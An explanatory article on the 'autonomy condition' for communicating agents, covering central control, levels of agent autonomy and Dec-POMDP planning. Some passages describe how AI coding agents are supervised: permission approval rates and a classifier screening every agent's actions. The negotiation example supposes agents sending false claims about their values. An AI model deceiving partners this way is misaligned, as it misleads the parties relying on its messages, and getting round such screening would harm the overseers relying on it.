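# The autonomy condition in multi-agent learning: sensing, acting and deciding without central control

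## What the autonomy condition says and why it was proposed

The autonomy condition is a requirement that some researchers place on artificial agents that learn to communicate. An agent meets it if it senses and acts through its own sensors and actuators, makes its own decisions and is under no central control. Van Eecke and Beuls (2020) put it in roughly these words in a footnote to a short position paper, *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The paper is about emergent communication, in which signals that start out meaningless acquire a meaning as agents train or interact. Many machine-learning researchers had taken up the subject, and Van Eecke and Beuls asked them to adopt the standards of an older line of work, the "language game". In a language game, pairs of agents from a population talk about objects in front of them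 and revise their words according to how the exchange went.

They complained that the agents in the newer experiments often lacked autonomy. They conceded that this is not a problem in itself, since most of those experiments aim only at a language that solves the task at hand. But they argued that the lack of autonomy affects what kind of language emerges and whether the agents can be used outside the experiment.

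### The four clauses and their companions

The clause about sensors means that everything an agent knows about the world comes through its own perception. Two robots facing the same table from opposite ends see different things, and neither may use the other's camera or read the objects' true positions from the simulator. The clause about actuators means that an agent affects the world, and other agents, only by moving, signalling or doing whatever else its body or program allows, so it may not write directly into a partner's memory. "Own decisions" means that the agent chooses each action by its own rule.

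Van Eecke and Beuls exclude "any form" of central control but do not define it further. One workable reading is that central control means a single process that chooses actions for several agents, or changes how they choose, using information or access that no single agent has. Including changes to how agents choose extends the condition to training, where it conflicts with common practice. This reading still permits a good deal. For example, the experimenter's program in a language game can pick which two agents meet, which of them speaks and what scene they see, because it does not tell either agent what to say or how to revise its vocabulary afterwards.

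Van Eecke and Beuls pair the definition of autonomy with other requirements. Agents should not be able to read each other's minds or broadcast. Interactions should be local, open only to the agents who take part in them. Learning should be decentralised, so that only the participants can learn from the outcome. They argue that without mind-reading, a language can arise among agents that differ in hardware and software. Local interaction and decentralised learning make the language self-organising, and self-organising systems can repair themselves after large disturbances. They also want agents that can both speak and understand, and languages that people can interpret and that can grow, but an agent could be fully autonomous without meeting any of these further requirements.

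These demands go back further in the same research tradition. Steels (1998), in *The Origins of Ontologies and Communication Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, had already ruled out inspecting another agent's internal states. *A Practical Guide to Studying Emergent Communication through Grounded Language Games* (2020) describes games that two agents play locally, without central control or mind-reading. The newest restatement is *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026), by Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, including Van Eecke and Beuls. Its agents share only the symbols they exchange and feedback on whether an exchange succeeded. The paper lists the design choices that keep recent neural models from capturing how a language evolves in a community: agents that can only speak or only listen, populations of two, and the sharing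 of gradients or internal representations between agents. Strictly speaking, only the sharing breaks the autonomy condition; the other choices fall short of the wider standards. The paper's own populations, of up to 1,000 agents, learned without any such sharing. At the largest size, they succeeded in about 96% of test exchanges, so neural agents can meet the requirement at least in a simple game.

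Some researchers set a stricter condition. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) paired agents with different vision networks and let them exchange only sequences of discrete tokens. They ruled out gradients between agents, shared parameters and a shared task reward. They worry that a common reward ties the agents to one objective, so that a symbol may survive because it serves that objective and not because it fits what each agent sees. Van Eecke and Beuls, by contrast, allow both participants to learn from the success or failure of a game. This is consistent with the reading of central control above, since each participant can observe the outcome for itself.

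### Agents, rewards and policies

Most of the experiments in dispute use reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an agent as an entity that receives information about its environment and can choose among actions that influence it. In the book's running example, three robots collect apples on a grid. Each robot and apple has a skill level, and robots standing next to an apple can take it if their levels add up to at least the apple's level, so some apples need teamwork. An agent's observation is the information it receives at each step. Its reward is the number it gets back, for instance +1 when any robot collects an apple. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed so far.

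The aim, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is to find the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T)]

Here s is the situation at each step, a is the action the policy selects, R is the reward, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes.

The policy is now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. The gradient measures how fast the expected reward would rise or fall if each weight were increased slightly. Training repeatedly estimates the gradient and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward. An agent can do this for its own weights using only its own experience, but carrying a listener's error back into the speaker's weights requires the training program to work inside both networks at once.

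When several agents learn together, the best policy for each depends on what the others do. The usual notion of a stable outcome is the Nash equilibrium, which Murphy defines as a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. There may be many such equilibria. Suppose two robots keep meeting in a corridor. If both always keep left, they pass safely and neither does better by switching. The same holds if both keep right. But if a robot from a left-keeping pair meets one from a right-keeping pair, they collide, although each had learned its task perfectly. Keeping left and keeping right are conventions, as words are, because each is one of several equally good options and works only if the partner uses it too.

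### The time of learning and the time of acting

Central control can operate while agents act, while they learn, or at both times. Write h₁, h₂ and h₃ for the local histories of the three apple-collecting robots, that is, the record of each one's own observations and actions. A central controller has a single policy that takes in everything and gives out everything:

(a₁, a₂, a₃) = π(h₁, h₂, h₃)

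Each robot has six possible actions, so the controller picks among 6³ = 216 combinations at every step. Under decentralised execution each robot has a policy of its own and picks among six:

aᵢ = πᵢ(hᵢ)

Messages from the other robots may be part of hᵢ, but only once they have arrived as something that the robot observes.

The second equation does not restrict how πᵢ is produced. Agents are often trained in a simulator, where a program can access everything. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) counts as centralised any information or coordination that agents use in learning but lack when they act. Examples are the other agents' policies, their network parameters, or an estimate of how well the whole team is doing. After training, each agent acts without this information or coordination. Amato describes this combination of centralised training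 and decentralised execution as the most common one in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

The typical agent in this field therefore satisfies the autonomy condition when acting but not when learning. Applications differ in how much central control they allow. Albrecht and colleagues point out that cars in city traffic cannot realistically send all their camera and sensor data to one another in real time, so each car needs its own policy, but a manufacturer can still train many cars together in simulation first. In a financial market, even joint training is impossible because trading firms do not know how their rivals will act. Van Eecke and Beuls want autonomy during both learning and acting, so their companion requirement of decentralised learning also rules out using a simulator's privileged information for training.

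### Why ask for it

One scientific reason for the condition is that human beings developed language without access to each other's brains, so a simulation that grants such access is a poor model of how language arose. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer (2020) make this case independently in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Computational Tool for Language Evolution Research*. They grant that centralised learning solves complex problems efficiently and that decentralised learning performs worse. But they argue that centralised learning is biologically implausible, and that a theory of language evolution ought to explain the instability that appears when every agent learns separately. They also object to idealised channels that deliver a signal straight to the other agents, whereas human speech has to pass through a vocal tract and a noisy room. This reason holds even if nobody ever puts the agents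 to practical use.

The other reason is practical, and it is more contested among people who build systems. Van Eecke and Beuls state in a single sentence that non-autonomous agents run into problems when they have to learn to communicate with agents outside the same central control, including humans, or with agents built on different hardware or software.

1. Once in use, agents will meet interlocutors, people included, who are outside the central control under which the agents learned. (An interlocutor is whoever an agent exchanges messages with.)
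2. Centralised learning uses access that such interlocutors do not give.
3. Communication that agents learned with that access fails, or cannot adapt, once the access is gone.
4. So designers should train agents autonomously if they mean them for such encounters.

The first premise is a forecast about how people will use agents. Steels gave reasons for it in 1998, when he argued against agreeing on one vocabulary in advance and building it into every agent. He doubted that the world would ever agree on a vocabulary for every domain. He also noted that multi-agent systems are typically open, with new needs arising and no central point from which to send revised conventions to agents already in operation. He proposed instead a community that newcomers could join at any time, learning the group's words as they went.

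Premise 2 concerns methods. A person has no network parameters for a training program to read, and a rival company will not share its agent's parameters. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an especially direct form of access. When two networks exchange continuous vectors (lists of real numbers) instead of symbols, learning signals can flow back through the messages. This effectively gives each agent access to the other's internal states, so the pair amounts to one large network. Discrete symbols block that flow, which Lazaridou and Baroni argue makes such simulations genuinely "multi-agent".

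Premise 3, on what happens when the access goes away, combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that an agent might fail at first contact because its signals mean nothing to a stranger. The second is that it might be unable to recover because its way of learning needs gradients or observations that the stranger does not supply. The sentence from Van Eecke and Beuls is mostly about recovery, since it concerns agents that still have to learn to communicate with the outsider. Lazaridou and Baroni address first contact. They note that researchers normally test agents with the same partners they trained with, which measures "how well they overfit their interlocutors". But their concern is the closed circle of partners, and agents can learn in one without central control. For premise 3 to hold as written, losing the access must do harm beyond that of having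 known few partners.

To reach their conclusion, Van Eecke and Beuls must also assume, though they do not say so, that agents trained autonomously would cope better with the same unfamiliar partners. A direct test would pair both kinds of agent with partners that neither had encountered.

### Two senses of "non-aligned"

Calling the outsiders in the first premise "non-aligned interlocutors" would be ambiguous, because the phrase has two senses. In one, the partner did not train with the agent and so may not share its conventions. Suppose two delivery robots from separate training runs meet at a narrow door. Both want to get through without a collision, but one sends the symbol 7 to mean "go ahead" and the other has learned that 7 means "wait", so they misunderstand each other.

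In the other sense, the partner's interests differ. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a negotiation game in which two agents divide a set of objects, and each has private values for them. One agent may value peppers highly and cherries not at all. If an agent signals that it badly needs the peppers, the other may understand the message and still have good reason to doubt it, because the sender loses nothing by sending it and might win a better share with a false claim.

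A stranger can be non-aligned in both senses, in one or in neither. More practice with the partner's signals may fix the problem at the door, but it gives the negotiator no reason to believe what it hears. The premise about lost access mainly concerns the first sense, since that access was a means of arriving at common signals. Van Eecke and Beuls also use the verb "align", by which they mean that two agents strengthen the words that worked in a game and weaken the ones that failed. Aligning in this way could teach the two robots a common meaning for 7. It would give the negotiators a common word for peppers, but they would still disagree over who gets them.

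## What researchers have meant by an autonomous agent

Researchers called software agents autonomous long before anyone trained neural networks to signal to each other, but they never agreed on what the word required. Carabelea, Boissier and Florea, in *Autonomy in multi-agent systems*, noted that most definitions of an agent rest on autonomy, although the field has no agreed definition of it. This is still largely true. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that even "agent" lacks a standard definition, and that leading AI companies stress different properties when they use the term.

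In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) argued that autonomy is a relation. People treat it as something a system has by itself, which is part of the trouble. In slides for a later talk, Castelfranchi (2011) described the relation as X being autonomous from Y, in a given context, with regard to a given goal or action. A delivery robot may be autonomous from its dispatcher in choosing a route but not in choosing which parcel to carry. It may also lose its choice of route when it enters a warehouse where a central computer directs all traffic.

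The autonomy condition requires an agent to be autonomous from the other agents and from any process that controls several of them, both when it acts and when it learns. A person may supervise the agent closely as long as the agent still makes its own choices, and its goals may come from someone else. Older definitions concern autonomy from other parties and in other respects, so two people can disagree about whether a system is autonomous merely because each means autonomy from a different party.

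### The older definitions

Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) give the definition closest to the autonomy condition in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*. They call a system autonomous if it can act without the direct intervention of humans or other agents, and if it controls its own actions and internal state. Control over internal state means that no other agent may write into its memory. Even a thermostat meets this definition, as does a small Unix program that displays an icon when mail arrives. Jennings and colleagues call neither an agent, because they reserve that word for systems that are also flexible, meaning systems that respond to changes in a timely way, take the initiative and interact with others.

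They deal with sensing separately. Their counterexample is MYCIN, an expert system that received its information through a user and gave its advice to a third party. Such a system fails the autonomy condition's requirement for sensors and actuators, however well it reasons. They also list "no global system control" as a characteristic of a multi-agent system, alongside decentralised data. In their scheme, then, an agent's control over itself is separate from the absence of a controller over the group. The autonomy condition requires both, but a system can satisfy either without the other.

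Maes, a pioneer of agent research at MIT, defined autonomous agents in 1995 as systems that inhabit a complex, changing environment, sense and act in it autonomously, and so achieve the goals or tasks they were designed for. The definition doesn't explain "autonomously", but it makes clear that the goals can be the designer's.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that separates agents from ordinary programs. Their definition requires a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its later input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. A spell checker that corrects mistakes as someone types might pass. Franklin and Graesser allow the agenda to be designed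 in by another agent, so they accept that a thermostat counts as an autonomous agent, though as an extreme case.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Russell and Norvig take Y to be the designer. They call an agent autonomous to the extent that it relies on its own experience rather than on knowledge its designer built in. Jennings and colleagues describe this as a stronger sense of the word. The thermostat no longer qualifies, since its whole rule was set at the factory. This is the only one of these definitions concerned with where an agent's behaviour came from, which makes it the natural precursor of the demand for decentralised learning. But it does not settle whether learning must be decentralised. An apple-collecting robot trained using the cameras of all three robots has learned from experience, though much of that experience was not its own.

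Castelfranchi set the strictest standard. His 1995 paper distinguishes executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent pursues a goal, from motivational autonomy, which concerns what goal it pursues. A motivationally autonomous agent adopts another's goal only when doing so serves a goal it already has. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) makes a similar distinction with three tiers: objects, agents (objects with goals) and autonomous agents, which generate their own goals. The autonomy condition makes sense only as a requirement for executive autonomy. If it required motivational autonomy, hardly any reinforcement learner could meet it, because the experimenter chooses the reward, and the agents in language games would fail too, because their designers set them the goal of communicating.

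Castelfranchi also wanted agents to control their own beliefs, which bears directly on communication. An agent should accept a claim because it finds it relevant and credible. Promises and threats cannot make an agent believe something, though they can change what it does. In the negotiation over peppers and cherries, a seller might pay the other agent to act as if the peppers were essential to it, but the payment would not be evidence that they were.

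### Objects, agents and refusal

Jennings and colleagues explain autonomy best by contrasting agents with objects, the building blocks of much ordinary software. An object bundles data with procedures, called methods, that work on it. A bank-account object might hold a balance and offer a method for withdrawing money. Other parts of the program cannot alter the balance directly, so the object has control over its state. But once the programmer has made the withdrawal method available, any other object can call it at any time, and the account object does not control whether it runs.

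If agent *j* wants agent *i* to do something, it sends a request, and *i*, unlike an object, decides whether to comply. The paper's slogan is "Objects do it for free; agents do it for money." When one team designs all the objects in a program, it can assume that they serve a common purpose. Agents built by different organisations share no such purpose, so *j* may ask for something that is against *i*'s interests. The distinction depends on who decides, whatever the programming language, so a programmer can build agents out of objects by placing the decision inside the method. The withdrawal procedure, for example, could first check whether it should go ahead.

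The Contract Net Protocol is an early scheme for sharing out work through requests. An agent with a task to hand over announces it, other agents bid according to how well they think they could do it, and the best bidder gets the job. An agent that is already busy need not bid. The announcing agent doesn't need to know the others' workloads, because each agent considers its own when deciding whether to bid.

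The difference between a method call and a request matters for a study of communication. A method call needs no interpretation beyond a fixed interface, because the method the caller names will run. An agent that receives a request has to work out what it means, whether to believe the information that comes with it, and what to do. Signals can acquire meaning through use, or be misunderstood, only when the receiver interprets them in this way.

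Agents built on language models often still work together through tool calls, which are close to method calls. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a well-defined prompt going in and a well-defined result coming out. They have trouble dealing with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Calling a system "multi-agent" therefore does not establish that any of its parts could refuse a request.

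An agent that can refuse may still be limited in what it can do. Franklin and Graesser discuss Sumpy, a program that looks after a Unix file system using four simple subagents, which wander through directories, compress files, back them up or put the program to sleep. Some of these can suppress the actions of others. Franklin and Graesser argue that the wandering subagent is still autonomous even if the compressing one can stop it, just as a person in a lift or in jail is still autonomous despite having lost some freedom of movement, since any environment limits what an agent can do. The comparison works for an occasional block, but it fails if the blocking process can rule out every option but one, because that process has then made the choice.

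### Autonomy as freedom from supervision

People who build AI agents today mostly call a system autonomous when it works without a person directing it. Lassiter and Bent define autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and they quote OpenAI's description of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Engineers have graded this independence for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for remotely operated undersea machines, and also mentions the levels for self-driving cars. For software agents, it adopts the five levels proposed by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*.

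Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and they name each level of autonomy after the user's role. Their running example is a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked.
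2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for preferences, for instance which literature to explore further. The user can pause it and request changes but cannot take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent comes back only when it is stuck or needs a signature, such as a password for a database or consent to a consequential step.
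5. **Observer.** The agent does everything. The user can read its logs and switch it off.

The level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent operates at a low level if its developer makes it consult the user before each step. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs calculations all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

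Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, so the user may itself be an AI system. A chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent is that agent's user. This makes the levels more relevant to multi-agent control, since they can describe how much an orchestrating agent involves itself in a worker's task. On this scale, an agent that stops to ask its user a question shows less autonomy, and they expect that a system of only level-5 agents might have very sparse communication. Under the autonomy condition, by contrast, asking a partner questions does not make an agent less autonomous, because the answers are further observations on which it bases its own decision.

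Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured supervision by examining how people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and how outside developers used its models. One measure was the length of a turn, the time Claude Code worked before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that better models could not fully explain it.

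The agent's autonomy also depended on users' habits. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they had moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when needed. Anthropic describes this autonomy as something the model, the user and the product produce together.

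A change of settings can therefore raise an agent's autonomy overnight. When Anthropic ran that study, users approved each action by hand by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that from 14 August 2026 new sessions on three of its plans would start in a mode where a separate classifier program screens the agent's actions. Manual approval already provided little supervision, so an agent classed at the approver level can work almost unsupervised. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, reports Anthropic's figures. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and when 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command during a coding session, only 13.6% of them stopped it. The classifier stopped 89%.

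Researchers disagree about how to measure this kind of autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, which avoids the cost and risk of running it on a task. Feng and colleagues object that scoring the code does not capture how the agent and its user actually interact. They would run the agent on a task alone and, if it fails, increase the help it gets until it succeeds. The least help it needs determines its level of autonomy. Neither method would reveal whether the agent had learned under central control, because two agents could have identical code and need the same amount of help after different training.

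### Passing one test and failing the other

Forty warehouse robots could work for a month with nobody in the building while one program receives all forty camera feeds and picks every robot's next move. If users could intervene only by cutting the power, the fleet would operate at level 5. But no single robot would meet the autonomy condition, because the program would make every decision and base each robot's movements partly on the other robots' camera feeds. If two robots flashed lights at each other in a doorway, the lights would carry no information that the program didn't already have.

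One example is a pair of scheduling assistants that work for employees of different firms and were trained by different companies. Each asks its user about preferences before every reply, which puts it at level 3, and its turns would be short by Anthropic's measure. The pair still meets the autonomy condition while acting, because each assistant reads only its own mailbox and calendar and chooses its own reply, and no process has access to both assistants. It also meets the condition while learning, as long as each assistant picks up the other's habits only from the messages it receives.

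The two tests can give different results because they concern independence from different parties. Freedom from supervision is independence from the user, while the autonomy condition concerns independence from the other agents and from whatever might control them jointly. A report that a system is "highly autonomous" in today's usual sense is therefore no evidence about how it will cope with a partner from outside.

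### What counts as central control

A process does not meet the working definition of central control if it affects only one agent, leaves the agents' choices unchanged, or has no special access. Six cases test where the boundary lies.

| Case | Own sensors and actuators | Own decisions | No central control while acting | No central control while learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Holds | Holds, by a fixed rule | Holds | Nothing to learn |
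| Remotely piloted drone | Holds | Fails | Holds for one drone; fails if one program flies many | Not at issue |
| Worker under an orchestrating agent | Usually holds | Holds for how to do the task, less for which task | Depends on how the orchestrator intervenes | Usually fails, if one developer trained both |
| Two copies of one model, separate memories | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails for what training put in; holds for what each copy learns later |
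| Two agents with one owner | Holds | Holds | Holds, unless the owner's software chooses for both | Holds, unless the owner retrains them on pooled records |
| Traders on one platform | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |

A thermostat meets every part of the autonomy condition that applies to it, which shows that the condition requires little intelligence. An occupant who turns the dial changes how only that thermostat chooses. But if a building's computer reads the temperature in every room and resets all the dials accordingly, the thermostats are under central control, even though each still has its own sensor and switch.

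**The drone** has sensors and actuators, but a pilot makes the decisions. If the pilot flies only one drone, there is no central control, yet the drone still doesn't decide for itself. This can change with the situation, since many drones fly home by themselves when the radio link fails and make their own decisions during those minutes. Drone and pilot can also be counted together as a single agent, which meets the condition, as would the fleet of forty warehouse robots if it were counted as one agent. Franklin and Graesser accept this kind of double description, and call Sumpy both an agent and a multi-agent system. For questions about communication, it makes sense to draw the boundary between the parties whose messages are under study. A fleet counted as one agent is autonomous, but it contains no separate agents to communicate with each other.

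**The worker under an orchestrator** is the hardest case, and it is common in practice. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead and 999 helpers that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent had its own virtual machine, with a command line and a file editor but no internet access. The lead was told to split up the problem and assign the parts. The helpers were told to expect work from the lead and to ask it about unclear tasks. A shared database let them claim tasks and leave notes.

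Each helper therefore saw only its own machine and what others had written in the shared records, and it worked out for itself how to prove the statement it was given. The lead influenced the helpers through messages that they read. In Castelfranchi's terms, the helpers had executive autonomy but little motivational autonomy, and the condition requires only executive autonomy. The shared database let one agent address everyone at once, but that violates the separate requirement that interactions be local.

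A single classifier checked every command and file edit from all 1,000 agents before it was carried out. The classifier could block an action but did not choose what the agent tried next.

An orchestrator that reads the full working records of all its workers and rewrites their stored notes to make them agree exercises central control, because it uses access that no worker has to change how several agents choose. With language models, sending a message can be hard to distinguish from altering an agent's state, since an orchestrator that starts a new worker often writes everything the worker knows about its task. A fair test is whether the worker can afterwards gather its own evidence and object that the instructions are mistaken. If it can, the orchestrator has briefed the worker, unless the orchestrator can also go back and delete that evidence, in which case it controls the worker.

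**Two copies of one language model** run on identical weights. In the notation of the previous section, both have the same policy π, but each applies it to its own local history:

a₁ = π(h₁),  a₂ = π(h₂)

No central controller chooses for both copies, so they act autonomously even if they often choose alike. Two thermostats of the same make also behave alike without joint control. If the copies also shared one memory, h₁ and h₂ would be the same, and the copies would be more accurately described as one agent with two sets of actuators.

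Learning is less simple, because the developer's training process fixed how both copies choose, using access to the weights that neither copy has. Training gives a language model words and habits of using them. People design the agents in a language game too, as they do all artificial agents, and typically start them with the same learning program, but that program gives them only a way to acquire words. So the copies' initial conventions come from central control, but an abbreviation that they work out during a conversation, and that each records in its own memory, is their own. The same reasoning applies to parameter sharing, in which researchers train one network and give every agent a copy.

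Even without any control, copies of an agent have a further advantage, because each can interpret an ambiguous message by considering what it would have meant itself. This is legitimate, but it doesn't work with strangers, so good communication between copies is only weak evidence that they would communicate well with anyone else. It is still some evidence, because a language model learned its words mainly from human writing, and outsiders know those words too.

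Two agents are not under central control just because one person owns them and sets their goals. Common ownership mainly makes the agents less likely to want different things, though they may still have incompatible conventions if the owner bought them from different makers. The owner can tell both to keep left in corridors without violating the autonomy condition, provided the instruction arrives as a message like any other. The condition fails if the owner's software pools their records every night and retrains both. An owner who reads both agents' private records and then sends each a detailed script is closer to the warehouse program, however the script is sent.

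The traders show the opposite combination. All the clauses hold, although the traders' interests conflict sharply. The platform sees every order, matches buyers with sellers and can halt the market, but it does not decide who buys what, and each trading firm trains its own agent. If the platform offered a tool that set prices for many sellers using all their confidential data, the sellers who used it would be under central control in their pricing but would still make all their other decisions themselves.

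### All or nothing, or a matter of degree

Van Eecke and Beuls exclude any form of central control, which suggests a plain yes or no. For decentralised execution there is indeed a sharp test. Let e stand for everything that agent i has not itself observed: the other agents' histories, the state of a controller, the true positions in the simulator. Execution is decentralised if

P(aᵢ | hᵢ, e) = P(aᵢ | hᵢ)

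P(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the agent takes action aᵢ given its local history. The equation means that once you know what the agent has observed, knowing more about the rest of the world doesn't help you predict what it will do. A warehouse robot whose next move depends on camera feeds it never received does not meet this condition.

Yet the piloted drone can satisfy the equation. If the pilot's order "turn left" counts as an observation, it is part of hᵢ, and a drone that always obeys is acting on its local history alone. The equation is useful for detecting hidden access but not for distinguishing obedience from judgement. That requires the contrast between objects and agents, which an engineer can test by keeping the order the same and varying what the drone's own camera shows. If the drone turns left even into a wall, the order alone determines what it does, and it is working as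 an object. If it turns left except when there is a wall, it makes part of the decision. How much it decides is a matter of degree, which an engineer could measure as the share of situations in which its own observations can change the outcome.

Central control also varies in how long it lasts and how many choices it covers. Jennings and colleagues describe early work on air traffic by Cammarata, in which each aircraft was an agent that planned its own flight. When two or more aircraft came too close, they agreed on one of them, for example the best informed, to plan conflict-free paths for them all for the length of the conflict. It would be misleading to call the whole system either centrally controlled or free of central control. It is more informative to say which choices a central process made, for which agents and when.

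Control during learning can be varied less easily over time. Supervision can be tightened or loosened with a setting, and a temporary planner returns control when the danger has passed. But once training has used other agents' observations to adjust an agent's weights, the adjustment affects how the agent acts in every later encounter, even when it acts entirely on its own.

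## Sensing and acting on local information

In planning theory, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) is an exact model of agents that sense and act for themselves. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) described it with in mind teams such as two robots pushing a box, which lose pushing time whenever they stop to communicate. The model covers only the acting half of the autonomy condition, because it doesn't specify how the agents get their policies.

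### The Dec-POMDP

Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines a Dec-POMDP by nine items, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩. For the three apple-collecting robots they are:

- I, the set of agents.
- S, the set of states. A state contains everything that matters for what happens next, such as where each robot stands and which apples remain.
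- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i. A joint action **a** = (a₁, a₂, a₃) has one action for each robot.
- T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** turns state s into state s′.
- R(s, **a**), the reward, a single number for the whole team.
- Oᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive.
- O(**a**, s′, **o**), the probability that the robots receive the observations **o** = (o₁, o₂, o₃) after **a** has led to s′.
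- H, the horizon, which is the number of steps.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

At every step the agents choose their actions simultaneously, the state changes, and each agent receives its own observation. No agent sees the state. What agent i has to go on after t steps is its local history:

hᵢ = (aᵢ,₀, oᵢ,₀, …, aᵢ,ₜ₋₁, oᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

The history matters because a single observation can be ambiguous. A robot that remembers passing an apple two steps ago can go back for it even if the apple is no longer in view. Amato warns that policies using only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

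A local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action for each local history. The team's joint policy is the product of the local ones:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × π₃(a₃ | h₃)

Each factor contains only that agent's own history, which makes the clauses on sensing and acting exact. The agent receives information only through oᵢ and affects the world only through aᵢ. Because the factors are multiplied, the agents' choices are independent once their histories are fixed. For example, if two robots each turn left or right with probability 1/2, they turn the same way only half the time. A central controller, whose policy π(**a** | **h**) need not split into factors, could toss one coin and turn both robots the same way every time. The robots can match this only if their histories share an observation, such as a flashing light.

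The autonomy condition doesn't require a single team reward. If each agent has its own reward, as traders on a platform do, the model is a partially observable stochastic game, but the joint policy still factors the same way.

### A game with two private bits

The following game shows how much an agent can lose by acting on local information. Two agents each see a private bit, x₁ and x₂. The bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each agent then names a bit, and the team wins only if each names the other's. With a central controller that sees both bits and tells each agent what to name, the team always wins.

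Without messages, an agent that doesn't guess at random has four possible rules: copy its own bit, flip it, always name 0, or always name 1. The team's chance of winning depends on the combination of rules its agents use.

| | Agent 2 copies | Agent 2 flips | Agent 2 always names the same bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 copies** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Agent 1 flips** | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Agent 1 always names the same bit** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

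If both agents copy their bits, they win when the bits are equal, and if both flip them, they win when the bits differ. If one copies and the other flips, they never win, because the copier is right only when the bits are equal and the flipper only when the bits differ. If both guess independently at random, they win 1/4 of the time.

Without messages, no rule wins with probability greater than 1/2. Agent 1's answer can depend on x₁ and on random numbers, but x₂ is independent of both, so agent 1 is right half the time whatever it does. The team wins only when both agents are right, so it cannot win more often than agent 1 is right. Copiers guess no better than agents tossing coins, but two copiers win twice as often as two coin tossers because they are both right on the same occasions.

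Copying and flipping are therefore conventions, and a copier from one training run may meet a flipper from another.

If each agent sends the other one bit, and they agree on what it means, the team can win every time, as it does with a central controller. If agent 2 sends the opposite of its bit and agent 1 takes the message literally, agent 1 is always wrong and the team does worse than it would without messages. Sending a message in only one direction doesn't help. If only agent 1 sends one, agent 2 is always right, but agent 1 is still right half the time, so the team wins half the time. Messages must also arrive on time. If the bits change every round and messages arrive a round late, the agents can again win at most half the time.

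### Why planning becomes harder

Bernstein and colleagues studied how hard it is to find a good policy. Given a Dec-POMDP, a number of steps and a target, is there a joint policy whose expected total reward reaches the target? They assumed fewer steps than states. The difficulty depends on who knows what:

- **One decision-maker who sees the state.** The problem is P-complete, so a computer can solve it in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It works backwards from the last step, finding the best action for each state.
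- **One decision-maker with incomplete information.** The problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer needs only a polynomial amount of memory but probably exponential time, because the best action can depend on the whole sequence of observations.
- **Two or more agents with separate information.** The problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and the solutions themselves may be exponentially long. Bernstein and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method exists, and they expect the worst cases to take doubly exponential time.

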